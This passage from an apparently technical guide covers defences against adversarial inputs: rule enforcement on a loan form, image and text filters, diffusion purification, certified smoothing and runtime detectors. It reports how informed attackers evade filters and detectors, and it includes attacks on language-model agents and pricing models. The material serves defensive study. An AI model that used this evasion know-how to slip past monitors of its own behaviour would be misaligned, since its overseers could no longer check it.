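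The system could **recompute** the instalment, replace the submitted 300 with 398.57, and continue processing the application. The false figure then has no effect, and an honest applicant notices nothing. It would be better still if the form didn't ask for the instalment at all. Recomputing works only for values that can be derived from others, and any false information in those other values carries over into the result.

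The lender could **clamp** a value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, as Almeida suggests, after testing whether this works in its own case. Zeng and colleagues tested a version that clamps any number more than three standard deviations from its average. On Lending Club data, clamping did not change the result under attack, because the attack moved each value by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely came near a limit. On two other datasets, clamping made the model worse at ranking fraudulent cases, possibly because extreme amounts are themselves a sign of fraud and clamping hides them.

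Tighter limits catch more manipulated values but also change more legitimate ones. *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) describes a check that clamps every number in synthetic training rows to between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the real data. If the lender applied the same limits, it would alter about 2,000 of its 100,000 applications for each numeric feature, nearly all of them honest.

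Finally, it could **send the application to a person**. This suits values that are rare but possible, such as the surgeon's income, because a reviewer can ask for a document. It is also slow, since reviewing 1,700 flagged applications a month at ten minutes each would take about 283 hours.

Almeida also mentions replacing the values of features that people exploit with a neutral value that has almost no average effect on the score. This can backfire if it is used whenever a value breaks a rule. If the neutral income is 2,600 dollars, an applicant who earns 1,500 gets a better score by entering an invalid income than by reporting the real one.

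The order of repairs matters when rules share features. Suppose the lender refused any instalment above 350 dollars. If it checked that limit first, the submitted 300 would pass, and the recomputed 398.57 would then reach the model unchecked. The lender should therefore recompute first and then check every rule. Zhao and colleagues ran into the same problem with a table of basketball statistics. Enforcing inequalities before recomputing equations left violations in 24 of 36 trials, while the reverse order left none.

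### One standard form, checked once

A rule protects the model only if the model reads the same value that the rule checked. One program may read "2,400" as two thousand four hundred, while another, set up for decimal commas, reads it as 2.4. If a request contains the income field twice, one program may keep the first figure and another the last. When the checking service and the scoring service read requests separately, the model can therefore score a number that no rule checked. The invisible characters in the fake billing notice described earlier exploited a similar mismatch between what people and software read.

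The server should read each request once and convert it into a standard form with fixed units, number formats and category names. It should then compute the derived values, check the rules, and pass those same values to the model. It should also keep the original text, because a clamped or recomputed value no longer shows what the sender submitted.

Mistakes in units can make a rule miss wrong values or reject correct ones. An applicant who earns 18,000 dollars a year and types that into the monthly box stays under the ceiling of 20,000, and appears to earn twelve times the real amount. If one service sends the interest rate as 1, meaning 1%, and another reads it as 100%, the instalment formula gives 12,000 dollars a month. A lender that rejects mismatches would then refuse every correct application, and one that recomputes the instalment would give the model an absurd value. Rounding can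 also make a rule reject correct values. The exact instalment is closer to 398.5717, so a rule that demands perfect equality would reject the correct 398.57 unless it has a tolerance of a cent.

Missing values cause failures that are harder to notice. If the software reads a blank as zero, an applicant who leaves existing debts empty gets a payment-to-income ratio of 0, the best possible. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that the usual encoding of categories in 0s and 1s has the same weakness. If the loan purpose is missing, all three of its numbers are 0. An attack program can't distinguish those zeros from real ones, so Silva and colleagues count any record with no active category as invalid. A lender can do the same, or add "not stated" as a fourth category and train the model on it.

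Computers use a special value, "not a number", for the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. In most programming languages, this value is neither greater nor less than any number. A rule written as "reject if income is below 0 or above 20,000" therefore lets it through, while "accept only if income is between 0 and 20,000" stops it. The check for made-up training rows mentioned above includes a test that every number is finite, which is worth copying even if the check's percentile limits aren't.

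The same code should prepare the training data. If it clamps incomes at 20,000 in live use but the training records contained incomes of 45,000, the model learned from values it will never receive again. If the training code filled blanks with the average income and the live code fills them with zero, the model will treat every blank as extreme poverty. Either mismatch makes the scores wrong even when nobody is attacking the system. Running past applications through the live rules before launch catches both faults and shows how many honest customers each rule would have stopped.

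### The lie that passes every rule

The applicant for the 12,000-dollar loan now leaves the instalment unchanged and raises the stated income from 48,000 dollars a year to 58,000. The new figure is a number, so it meets the type rule, and at 4,833 dollars a month it is well within the bounds. If the applicant pays 1,600 dollars a month on other debts, the lender's software computes a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.40, which is consistent with the false income.

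A relation between features can expose a false value only if it links that value to something the liar didn't or couldn't change. In this application, the only values that depend on income are those the software computes from it. Some rules even allow more as the false income rises. For example, a rule that caps the instalment at a tenth of monthly income allows 400 dollars at the true income and 483 at the false one.

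Only a source can confirm what an applicant reports, and the payroll record does this for applicants who allow the lookup. Asking the rest for payslips would cover everyone, but it would take staff time and lose customers.

It is cheaper to request payslips only when the stated income affects the decision. The lender can score each unverified application twice, once with the stated income and once with a cautiously low one, and request a payslip only if the two scores lead to different decisions. If 30,000 applications a month have no payroll record and the decisions differ for 3,000 of them, the lender needs 3,000 payslips instead of 30,000. Some will be forgeries, but forging a payslip carries a greater risk of prosecution than typing a false income.

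### How much enforcement stops

The most favourable evidence comes from 2021 experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues, who tried projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, on network and phishing data. Up to 82% of the altered records broke the learned rules. They then used a solver to repair these records so that they obeyed the rules, and counted any record it couldn't repair as correctly classified. This restored at most 34% of the model's accuracy, a result achieved on the phishing data. They conclude that constraints make a field naturally more robust.

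Two details weaken that conclusion. First, the time needed to learn the rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the team had cut the network data from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. Second, the attack ignored the rules while it ran. The same paper presents another attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

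Ben-Tov and colleagues later returned to the phishing data, enforcing Valiant's rules and using an attack designed for tabular data. In 87.6% of attempts, the attack fooled the model with a record that obeyed the rules, compared with a best rate of 60% in the 2021 paper. They attribute the improvement mainly to handling features on different scales and changing fewer of them. Much of the protection seen in 2021 therefore came from the weakness of the earlier attack. The team also edited 11 real phishing pages by hand, following the attack's output, and about 55% got past their own detector.

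Zeng and colleagues measured how much an attack that ignores the rules can mislead a tester. They ran such an attack on a credit model and discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 successful ones. An attack that recomputed the instalment after every step and changed only what a borrower controls produced an average of 2,832.3 successful valid records.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives the clearest picture of what is left after perfect enforcement, because it counts every invalid record as stopped. The paper tested five neural-network designs. It attacked only records from the class a defender most wants to catch, such as loans that went bad, and limited how far each record could move. The table shows the percentage of these records that each model classified correctly:

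| Model | Credit, no attack | Credit, attacked | Botnet, no attack | Botnet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

On the credit data, four of the five models were close to useless under attack even with perfect enforcement of the rules. The botnet data has 360 constraints, including a maximum packet size and a rule that an attacker can't reduce the number of connections. Under these constraints, three models stayed at 94% or above, but TabNet fell to zero. All of these models had ordinary training, and training on altered inputs changes several of the figures.

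The results also depend on how much computation the attack uses. Its fast first stage, which follows gradients, changed no decisions on the botnet data, so a tester who stopped there would have passed all five models. A slower search caused the failures. When the researchers doubled its rounds to 200, RLN and VIME both dropped below 40%, and at 1,000 rounds both reached zero, while TabTransformer and STG held steady.

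Since relations between features hinder an attacker, a defender might add more of them. Simonetto and colleagues tried this with engineered constraints and found them as effective as retraining the model on altered inputs. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the idea as giving the model extra features, computed from the existing ones by a complicated formula, which an attack program must then keep consistent. This may well slow down a program that edits the feature list directly. It does much less against someone filling in a form, because the lender's software would compute the extra features from the false 58,000, and the values would be consistent.

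## Filtering and transforming inputs before the model reads them

A false income that passes every boundary rule also survives an input filter, because rounding barely changes it. Filters suit photographs and text, which an attacker can alter through many small changes. Suppose the lender also asks applicants for a photograph of a payslip, which an image model checks for forgery, and a sentence about the loan's purpose, which a text classifier sorts.

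### Removing fine detail from images

The cheapest filters throw away detail that the model can do without. Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. For a brightness $v$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compute

$$q_b(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,v\big)}{2^b-1}.$$

Rounding each pixel's brightness to three bits leaves eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightnesses of 0.53 and 0.56 both become 0.571, so the filter removes an alteration of 0.03. But 0.49 becomes 0.429 while 0.52 becomes 0.571, so the same alteration grows to 0.143. The filter works best when few pixels lie near a rounding boundary. Handwritten digits are ideal because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Even rounding to one bit keeps the digit readable, and it removes changes of 0.30 to those pixels.

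Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A single white dot in a dark area vanishes because most of the pixels around it are dark. Median smoothing therefore removes large changes to a few pixels, which rounding leaves in place. Xu and colleagues found it more effective than smoothing by averages, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Non-local means is a slower method that averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture.

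JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. This rounding often removes slight alterations to the image. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested JPEG compression as a defense at quality 75 out of 100.

Xu and colleagues measured how much several filters reduced accuracy on clean images and how much they restored it on attacked ones. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. The attacked columns average up to eleven attacks, none of which was designed to get around the filter.

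| Filter | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84 | 2.27 | 69.70 | 2.78 |
| 5-bit colour | 94.55 | 20.55 | 69.40 | 30.56 |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11 | 44.82 | 68.00 | 52.11 |
| Median, 2×2 | 89.29 | 77.27 | 65.40 | 68.11 |
| Non-local means | 91.18 | 53.00 | 65.40 | 57.11 |

Median smoothing seems to do better on attacked ImageNet pictures than on clean ones because the attacked pictures were all made from ones the model had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label for most attacked pictures but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5.55 points.

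These filters take little computing time. In *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a traffic-monitoring system processed 100 clean images at 0.662 images a second with no filter, 0.648 with added Gaussian noise (about 2% slower) and 0.633 with a median filter (about 4% slower).

The attack in that study aimed to overload the system, not to obtain a particular wrong answer. Each altered image made the detector report hundreds of cars that weren't there, and each imaginary car triggered a compute-intensive number-plate model. When 10 of the 100 images were altered, throughput fell to 0.037 images a second. Adding noise raised it to 0.160 and smoothing raised it to 0.183, both less than a third of normal. When only one image was altered, noise raised throughput from 0.319 to 0.579 and smoothing raised it to 0.523, but the number-plate model still ran 242 times with noise and 364 times with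 smoothing, instead of the usual 64.

The tables in *AESOP* report speed and workload, but not how many cars the filtered system identified correctly. Smoothing raised the number-plate runs on clean images from 64 to 70, which hints that filtering changes benign inputs too. Li and colleagues don't describe an attack tuned to the filters, so the partial recovery was measured under conditions that favour the defence.

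### Random changes and redrawn images

An attacker who knows a fixed filter can plan for its effect. Some defences therefore change each image at random. One 2018 design enlarged every image to a random size and added a random border. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* averaged the model's predictions over random crops, which shift an alteration away from the position where it works best, but each extra crop requires another run of the model. OWASP warns that combining random transformations can reduce accuracy so much that developers have to retrain the model with them in place.

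Other filters reconstruct the image. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean ones. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both from 2018, use a generative model (one trained to produce realistic images) to find a plausible image close to the input.

Diffusion purification has largely taken over from these. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The filter adds noise to the input $x$ up to a chosen level,

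$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z,$$

where $z$ is random noise and a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise and so redraws the picture. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, an alteration of 0.03 shrinks to 0.028 and sits under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The model can't recover a pattern that faint, so it draws something typical instead. Small print on a payslip can disappear the same way.

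Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured how much a purifying filter lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. On 510 CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 95.10% without the filter and 89.00% with one purified copy of each picture. Averaging the answers on 50 purified copies raised it to 93.33% but took 50 times the work. On 100 ImageNet photographs, one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, and averaging recovered only two points.

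When an image contains small text, the size at which a filter processes it is critical. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put diffusion filters in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. Many such filters shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model was built for. Shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about writing in photographs, compared with 4.0 points when the filter processed the full-size picture in overlapping tiles.

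The 4.0 figure depends on a majority vote over 20 purified copies, whereas a single copy lost 10.8 points on average. Each copy took 1.41 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, so making 20 in sequence takes about 28 seconds. To process 100,000 payslips a month, the lender would need slightly more than one H100 running continuously. The original 200-step version of the filter took 63.70 seconds per copy.

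### Cleaning up text

Someone trying to fool a text classifier can insert invisible characters, swap letters for look-alikes or misspell key words. Character normalisation converts the text to a standard form before the classifier reads it. The Unicode standard defines a conversion that turns full-width letters and joined letters such as "ﬁ" into ordinary ones. It does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the identical-looking Latin "a", so a defender also needs a table of look-alikes and a rule that deletes invisible characters. Such a rule would have removed those in the fake billing notice described earlier.

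Using a lookup table to replace look-alike characters and remove invisible ones takes almost no time compared with running a neural classifier. How much this damages legitimate text depends on the language. Persian and several Indian scripts need invisible joining characters for correct spelling, and replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would garble a Bulgarian sentence. A safer rule replaces look-alikes only within words that mix alphabets.

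Spelling correction goes further, for example by turning "gamblnig debts" back into "gambling debts". Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tested this in 2019 on a classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative. Changing one well-chosen character per review lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and correcting the text first with a word-recognition model brought accuracy back up to 75%. The lender would have to run that second model on every application, and it may change an unusual surname or company name into a common word. Spelling correction also doesn't help if the applicant writes "entertainment costs" instead, because nothing is misspelled.

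### How the early results fell

Xu and colleagues measured the recovery rates in their table against attackers who didn't know about the filter. They warned that a filter alone was not a defence. In their example, an attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but the one-bit filter turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran adaptive attacks on the same kinds of filter. The attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of handwritten digits at every colour depth from one to eight bits. Rounding colours to fewer bits forced the attacker to change the image more. On CIFAR-10, the average change (in $L_2$ distance) grew from 0.214 to 0.945 at three bits, which was still too small to see. A 2×2 median filter did not increase the change needed, and one larger filter made digits easier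 to attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had passed their own tests. Most strong attacks follow the model's gradient. A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless as a guide without removing the altered inputs the attacker is looking for. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, where a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally causes a jump.
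- Stochastic gradients come from randomness, because a direction calculated for one random crop may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the signal shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

An attacker can get round each of these defences, for instance by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step or by averaging over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, with a success rate of only 45%.

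They also list signs that a defence looks strong in a test only because the attack's search is broken. A single-step attack may beat a repeated one, an attacker without access to the model's internals may beat one who has it, or random guessing may find altered inputs that the gradient search misses. The attack's success rate should also rise as the attacker is allowed larger changes, reaching 100% when there is no limit. OWASP adds that black-box attacks don't need gradients.

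Diffusion purification repeated the pattern. DiffPure, the best-known version, appeared in 2022 with a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Calculating the exact gradient through its many steps took more memory than testers had, so the original evaluation approximated it. Du and colleagues solved the memory problem by saving the intermediate pictures and recalculating each step when needed. The next table gives robust accuracy as first reported and after re-testing:

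| Filter and dataset | First reported | Re-tested | Re-test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 40.93% | 22% | Du and colleagues |
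| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 54.90% | 6.08% | Du and colleagues |

(The energy-based purifier cleans an image in up to 1,500 small random steps. Du and colleagues attacked a slightly smoother version of it, for which an approximate attack still gave 49.8%.)

The ImageNet re-test of DiffPure used only 100 images, so the 22% could be off by about eight points either way. Even the top of that range, about 30%, is far below 40.93%.

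How a test handles randomness matters almost as much as the gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one re-test of diffusion purification that measured 45.83% robustness and another that measured 16.8% after controlling the randomness. The gap suggests that much of the remaining protection comes from random numbers the attacker can't predict. That protection weakens if the attacker can resubmit the same picture. If an altered payslip gets through on 20% of random draws, it has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts.

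Testers can also make a defence look too weak by counting an attack as successful after it works on a single random draw. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy under an earlier attack was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues scored the same attack using 50 purified copies of each picture, the figure was 61.57%.

Papers on new filters continue to report high scores. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reached 69.08% on CIFAR-10, while the previous best method reached 39.16% in the same test. But that test approximates the filter's gradient. Du and colleagues got 86.08% with a similar approximation on DiffPure, but only 41.76% with exact gradients. The 69.08% is therefore best treated as an upper limit until someone attacks PurSAMERE using exact gradients.

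Lin and colleagues give the most recent comparison of cheap and expensive filters. Their agent had to choose one of five products on a web page, and the attacker could visibly alter the photograph of a wrong one. The table covers 60 attacked pages:

| Filter | Clean accuracy lost | Correct, attacker unaware | Correct, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
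| Gaussian noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, four steps, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The diffusion filter did far better than JPEG for about the same loss of performance on clean inputs, and took about a second per copy. Lin and colleagues call the diffusion figures under adaptive attack upper limits. Their attack averaged only two random draws at each step, while Du and colleagues used 20, so a more thorough attack could well lower the 80.8%. Keeping JPEG's quality setting secret offers limited protection. In a separate test on photographs containing text, JPEG at quality 20 gave 66.9% against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95 lowered that to 57.1%.

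A filter can also make attacks slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion filter that ran for two days on two A100 processors and left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1% on 64 pictures. The attack took an hour and a half of processor time per picture, against a weakened filter with only nine steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down doesn't count as robustness, and this is the right standard for worst-case claims. The delay still has some value for the lender, since the attackers seen so far mostly crop and blur, but that value disappears once someone finds a faster method.

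### Filters with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that small alterations can't change the answer. The system makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the result stays the same for every alteration whose $L_2$ size is below

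$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The formula is based on the worst possible model. If 90% of the noisy copies get answer A, the boundary that most helps an attacker is a straight one with A on one side, 1.28 standard deviations from the input, which is a distance of $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. Moving the input 0.3 towards this boundary cuts A's share to about 75%, and moving it 0.64 cuts it to 50%, equal to B's. With any other boundary, the attacker would have to move the input further, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how clever the attack is.

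The guarantee depends on the size of the alteration, and 0.64 is small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Spread evenly over all of them, an $L_2$ change of 0.64 is less than half of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even that. It also doesn't cover a small rotation, which changes many pixels at once.

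The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so a smoothed model that wrongly accepts a forged payslip will go on accepting it. Noise makes such mistakes more common, and the model usually needs training on noisy images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's smoothed model was right on 67% of clean ImageNet pictures, and they could guarantee a correct answer for 49% at a radius of 0.5.

The system also has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. Even if all 100 noisy copies get the same answer, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 1.9, but the lender would have to run the model 100,000 times for one payslip.

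The method transfers badly to the application form. On the 0-to-1 income scale used earlier, $\sigma = 0.5$ means adding noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars a month, and a decision that stays the same under that much noise hardly depends on income.

Stickers and other patches need a different guarantee because they can change a small area by any amount. Certified masking covers part of the picture and checks whether the model's answer changes. The defender chooses masks so that any patch up to a given size lies completely under at least one of them. PatchCleanser, published by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal in 2022, applies the masks one at a time and, if the answers differ, adds a second mask to any masked picture whose answer is in the minority. If the model classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch of that size can change the final answer.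 On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct answer for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. A set of 36 masks requires at least 36 model runs per picture, and the guarantee fails if the patch is larger than expected or the attacker uses two.

### When to filter every input

Filtering every input makes sense when it has almost no effect on honest users, such as deleting stray invisible characters from English text. Re-saving every photograph as a JPEG may be another example, provided the developers also trained the model on re-saved photographs.

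Whether a filter that loses accuracy is worth using depends on the share of inputs that are altered. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 payslip photographs a month, 200 of them altered, and its filters perform as they did on CIFAR-10 in Xu and colleagues' tests. Five-bit colour would correct the model's answer on about 37 altered photographs and add about 290 errors on unaltered ones, or about eight errors for each correction. The median filter would correct about 150 and add about 5,500 errors, or about 37 for each correction. Both estimates apply only to attackers who don't know about the filter.

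Because so few inputs are altered, comparing the raw and filtered answers, as described earlier, is the better choice. If the two roughly agree, the lender uses the raw answer, which preserves accuracy for most honest applicants. If they differ strongly, it can use the filtered answer, as OWASP suggests, or ask a person to look at the payslip. Either way, each photograph requires at least one extra model run, plus the filter. Rounding and smoothing need very little computation, but a diffusion filter needs more than the extra model run, so the lender might reserve it for large loans.

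Comparing the model's answers on the raw and transformed inputs doesn't work with randomised smoothing or certified masking. Their guarantees cover only the answer combined from many altered copies of the input, so the lender would lose them by falling back on the model's answer to the raw input.

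## Detecting altered inputs one at a time

A runtime detector calculates a suspicion score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using unaltered inputs. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they choose the score that 1% of unaltered inputs exceed. Detectors differ mainly in what the score measures.

### Four signals

One signal is how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations and allows for features that normally rise and fall together:

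$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ contains the average of each feature, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. Suppose the lender's honest applicants earn 3,000 dollars a month on average and ask to borrow 8,000, with standard deviations of 1,000 and 3,000 and a correlation of 0.8. Someone who earns 5,000 and asks for 14,000 is two standard deviations above both averages and has a distance of 2.1. Someone who earns 5,000 and asks for only 2,000 is also two standard deviations from each average, but has a distance of 6.3 because high earners rarely ask for so little. Separate range rules for income and loan amount would treat these two applicants alike.

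Image detectors often compare summary statistics because distances between raw pixels are less informative. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics, mostly describing fine detail and the strength and direction of edges, and passes them to a small classifier.

Other detectors use a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, MACS, in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. It compresses the activations of each chosen layer, groups them into clusters, and uses the training data to estimate which class each cluster indicates. It then compares these layer-by-layer estimates with the typical pattern for the class the network predicted.

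Three layers of the lender's payslip checker typically assign genuine payslips probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 of being genuine. For an altered payslip, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90. The network accepts both, but the altered payslip's similarity score is 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

A third approach trains a second classifier on unaltered and altered examples. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a copy of the original model, the verifier, to recover the correct label from altered images. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the original model's answer. If the payslip checker labels a payslip genuine and the verifier assigns that label a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

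The last signal, described earlier, is disagreement between the network's answers on the raw and filtered versions of an input. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing uses this signal. A related detector runs the network several times with random parts switched off, which is called dropout, and measures how much the answers vary.

### Ordinary-looking lies

Each signal works well against some alterations and poorly against others:

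| Signal | Often catches | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Out-of-range values, odd combinations | False values that are common among honest inputs |
| Internal activations | Layers that disagree with the final answer | Alterations tuned to imitate the chosen class inside the network |
| Second classifier | Alterations similar to its training examples | Other kinds of alteration |
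| Raw and filtered answers | Finely tuned changes that the filter destroys | Changes that survive the filter |

Visible patches, such as printed stickers, are often easier to detect than faint changes because they concentrate an unusual pattern in one place. But an attacker can sometimes design a patch to evade the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that such adaptive attacks easily got past a defence called SAC but had little effect on another, PAD. According to the paper, some defences rely on properties that a patch needs to be effective, so removing those properties also weakens the attack.

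The applicant who earns 2,400 dollars, asks for 6,000 and enters an income of 3,200 is much harder to catch. With the invented averages above, the lie raises the Mahalanobis distance from 0.68 to 1.39. If honest applications follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 38% of them are further from the average than that. A threshold low enough to catch this lie would therefore flag nearly 38,000 honest applications a month.

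Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, state a simple lemma about what a detector can't notice. They study language models that set prices, and attacks that change how market information is presented without changing the market itself. Write $T(x)$ for the quantities that a detector $D$ reads, so that $D(x) = d(T(x))$ for some function $d$, and write $\phi(x)$ for the input after the attack. Then

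$$T(\phi(x)) = T(x) \;\Rightarrow\; D(\phi(x)) = D(x).$$

The proof is a single substitution. In the lender's case, a detector that reads only credit-bureau data gives the same score whatever income the applicant enters.

Using more quantities can improve detection. Lee and Park trained simple classifiers on the pricing models' activations to separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones, and the classifiers did so perfectly in all eleven combinations of model and attack tested. However, Lee and Park tested them on the same attacks used in training. The separation was also perfect whether an attack hardly affected the market or affected it severely, so an alarm didn't indicate whether the pricing decision was harmful.

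Reading the whole loan application still doesn't reveal that the income is false. Someone who really earns 3,200 dollars could submit an identical form, so any detector that reads only the form must flag both applicants or neither.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

The standard warning about detectors comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They took ten detectors from seven recent papers and tested them on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, or on both. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

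- An unaware attacker targets only the classifier.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has to train a substitute on other data.

Their attack looked for the smallest change, in $L_2$ distance, that produced a chosen wrong answer. For the fully informed attacker, they added the detector to the quantity the attack minimised, so it searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

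| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "altered" class | 98.5% of altered digits caught | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| Separate classifier reading the image | 98% of altered digits caught | Always succeeded, with changes 13% larger |
| Separate classifier reading inner layers | 81% caught at 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
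| Main directions of variation in the image | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifier restricted to those directions | Not reported | Needed smaller changes than against an ordinary network |
| Main directions of variation in inner layers | 62% of digits caught at 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a set of images | Missed a set of 100 altered digits | Not needed |
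| Density of final-layer activations | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on digits, with changes starting to show |
| Variation under dropout | 75% of digits and 95% of CIFAR-10 caught | Succeeded 98% of the time, with much larger changes |
| Blurring before classification | Corrected 80% of the weakest attacks | Succeeded, with no larger changes |

The detector based on the image's main directions of variation relied on a quirk of MNIST. Natural MNIST digits have almost perfectly black borders, and the detector was picking up faint marks that the attack left there. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such borders, and the difference the detector relied on disappeared.

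The dropout detector resisted attacks best. It caught 60% of the altered images when Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with their usual method. They then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which raised their success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times larger than before, but people still couldn't see them.

Keeping the detector secret helped little, since an attacker who can train a similar one doesn't need to steal the original. Against the detector with an extra class, a partly informed attacker with half the training data succeeded 98% of the time, using changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model.

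A high score against an unaware attacker is therefore weak evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing against an informed attacker and reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) focuses on reducing false alarms. Its detector averages three scores based on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It raises an alarm only if this average passes a threshold and a separate linear classifier agrees. This second check can remove false alarms without the need for a higher threshold, which would also let through attacks with lower scores. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers.

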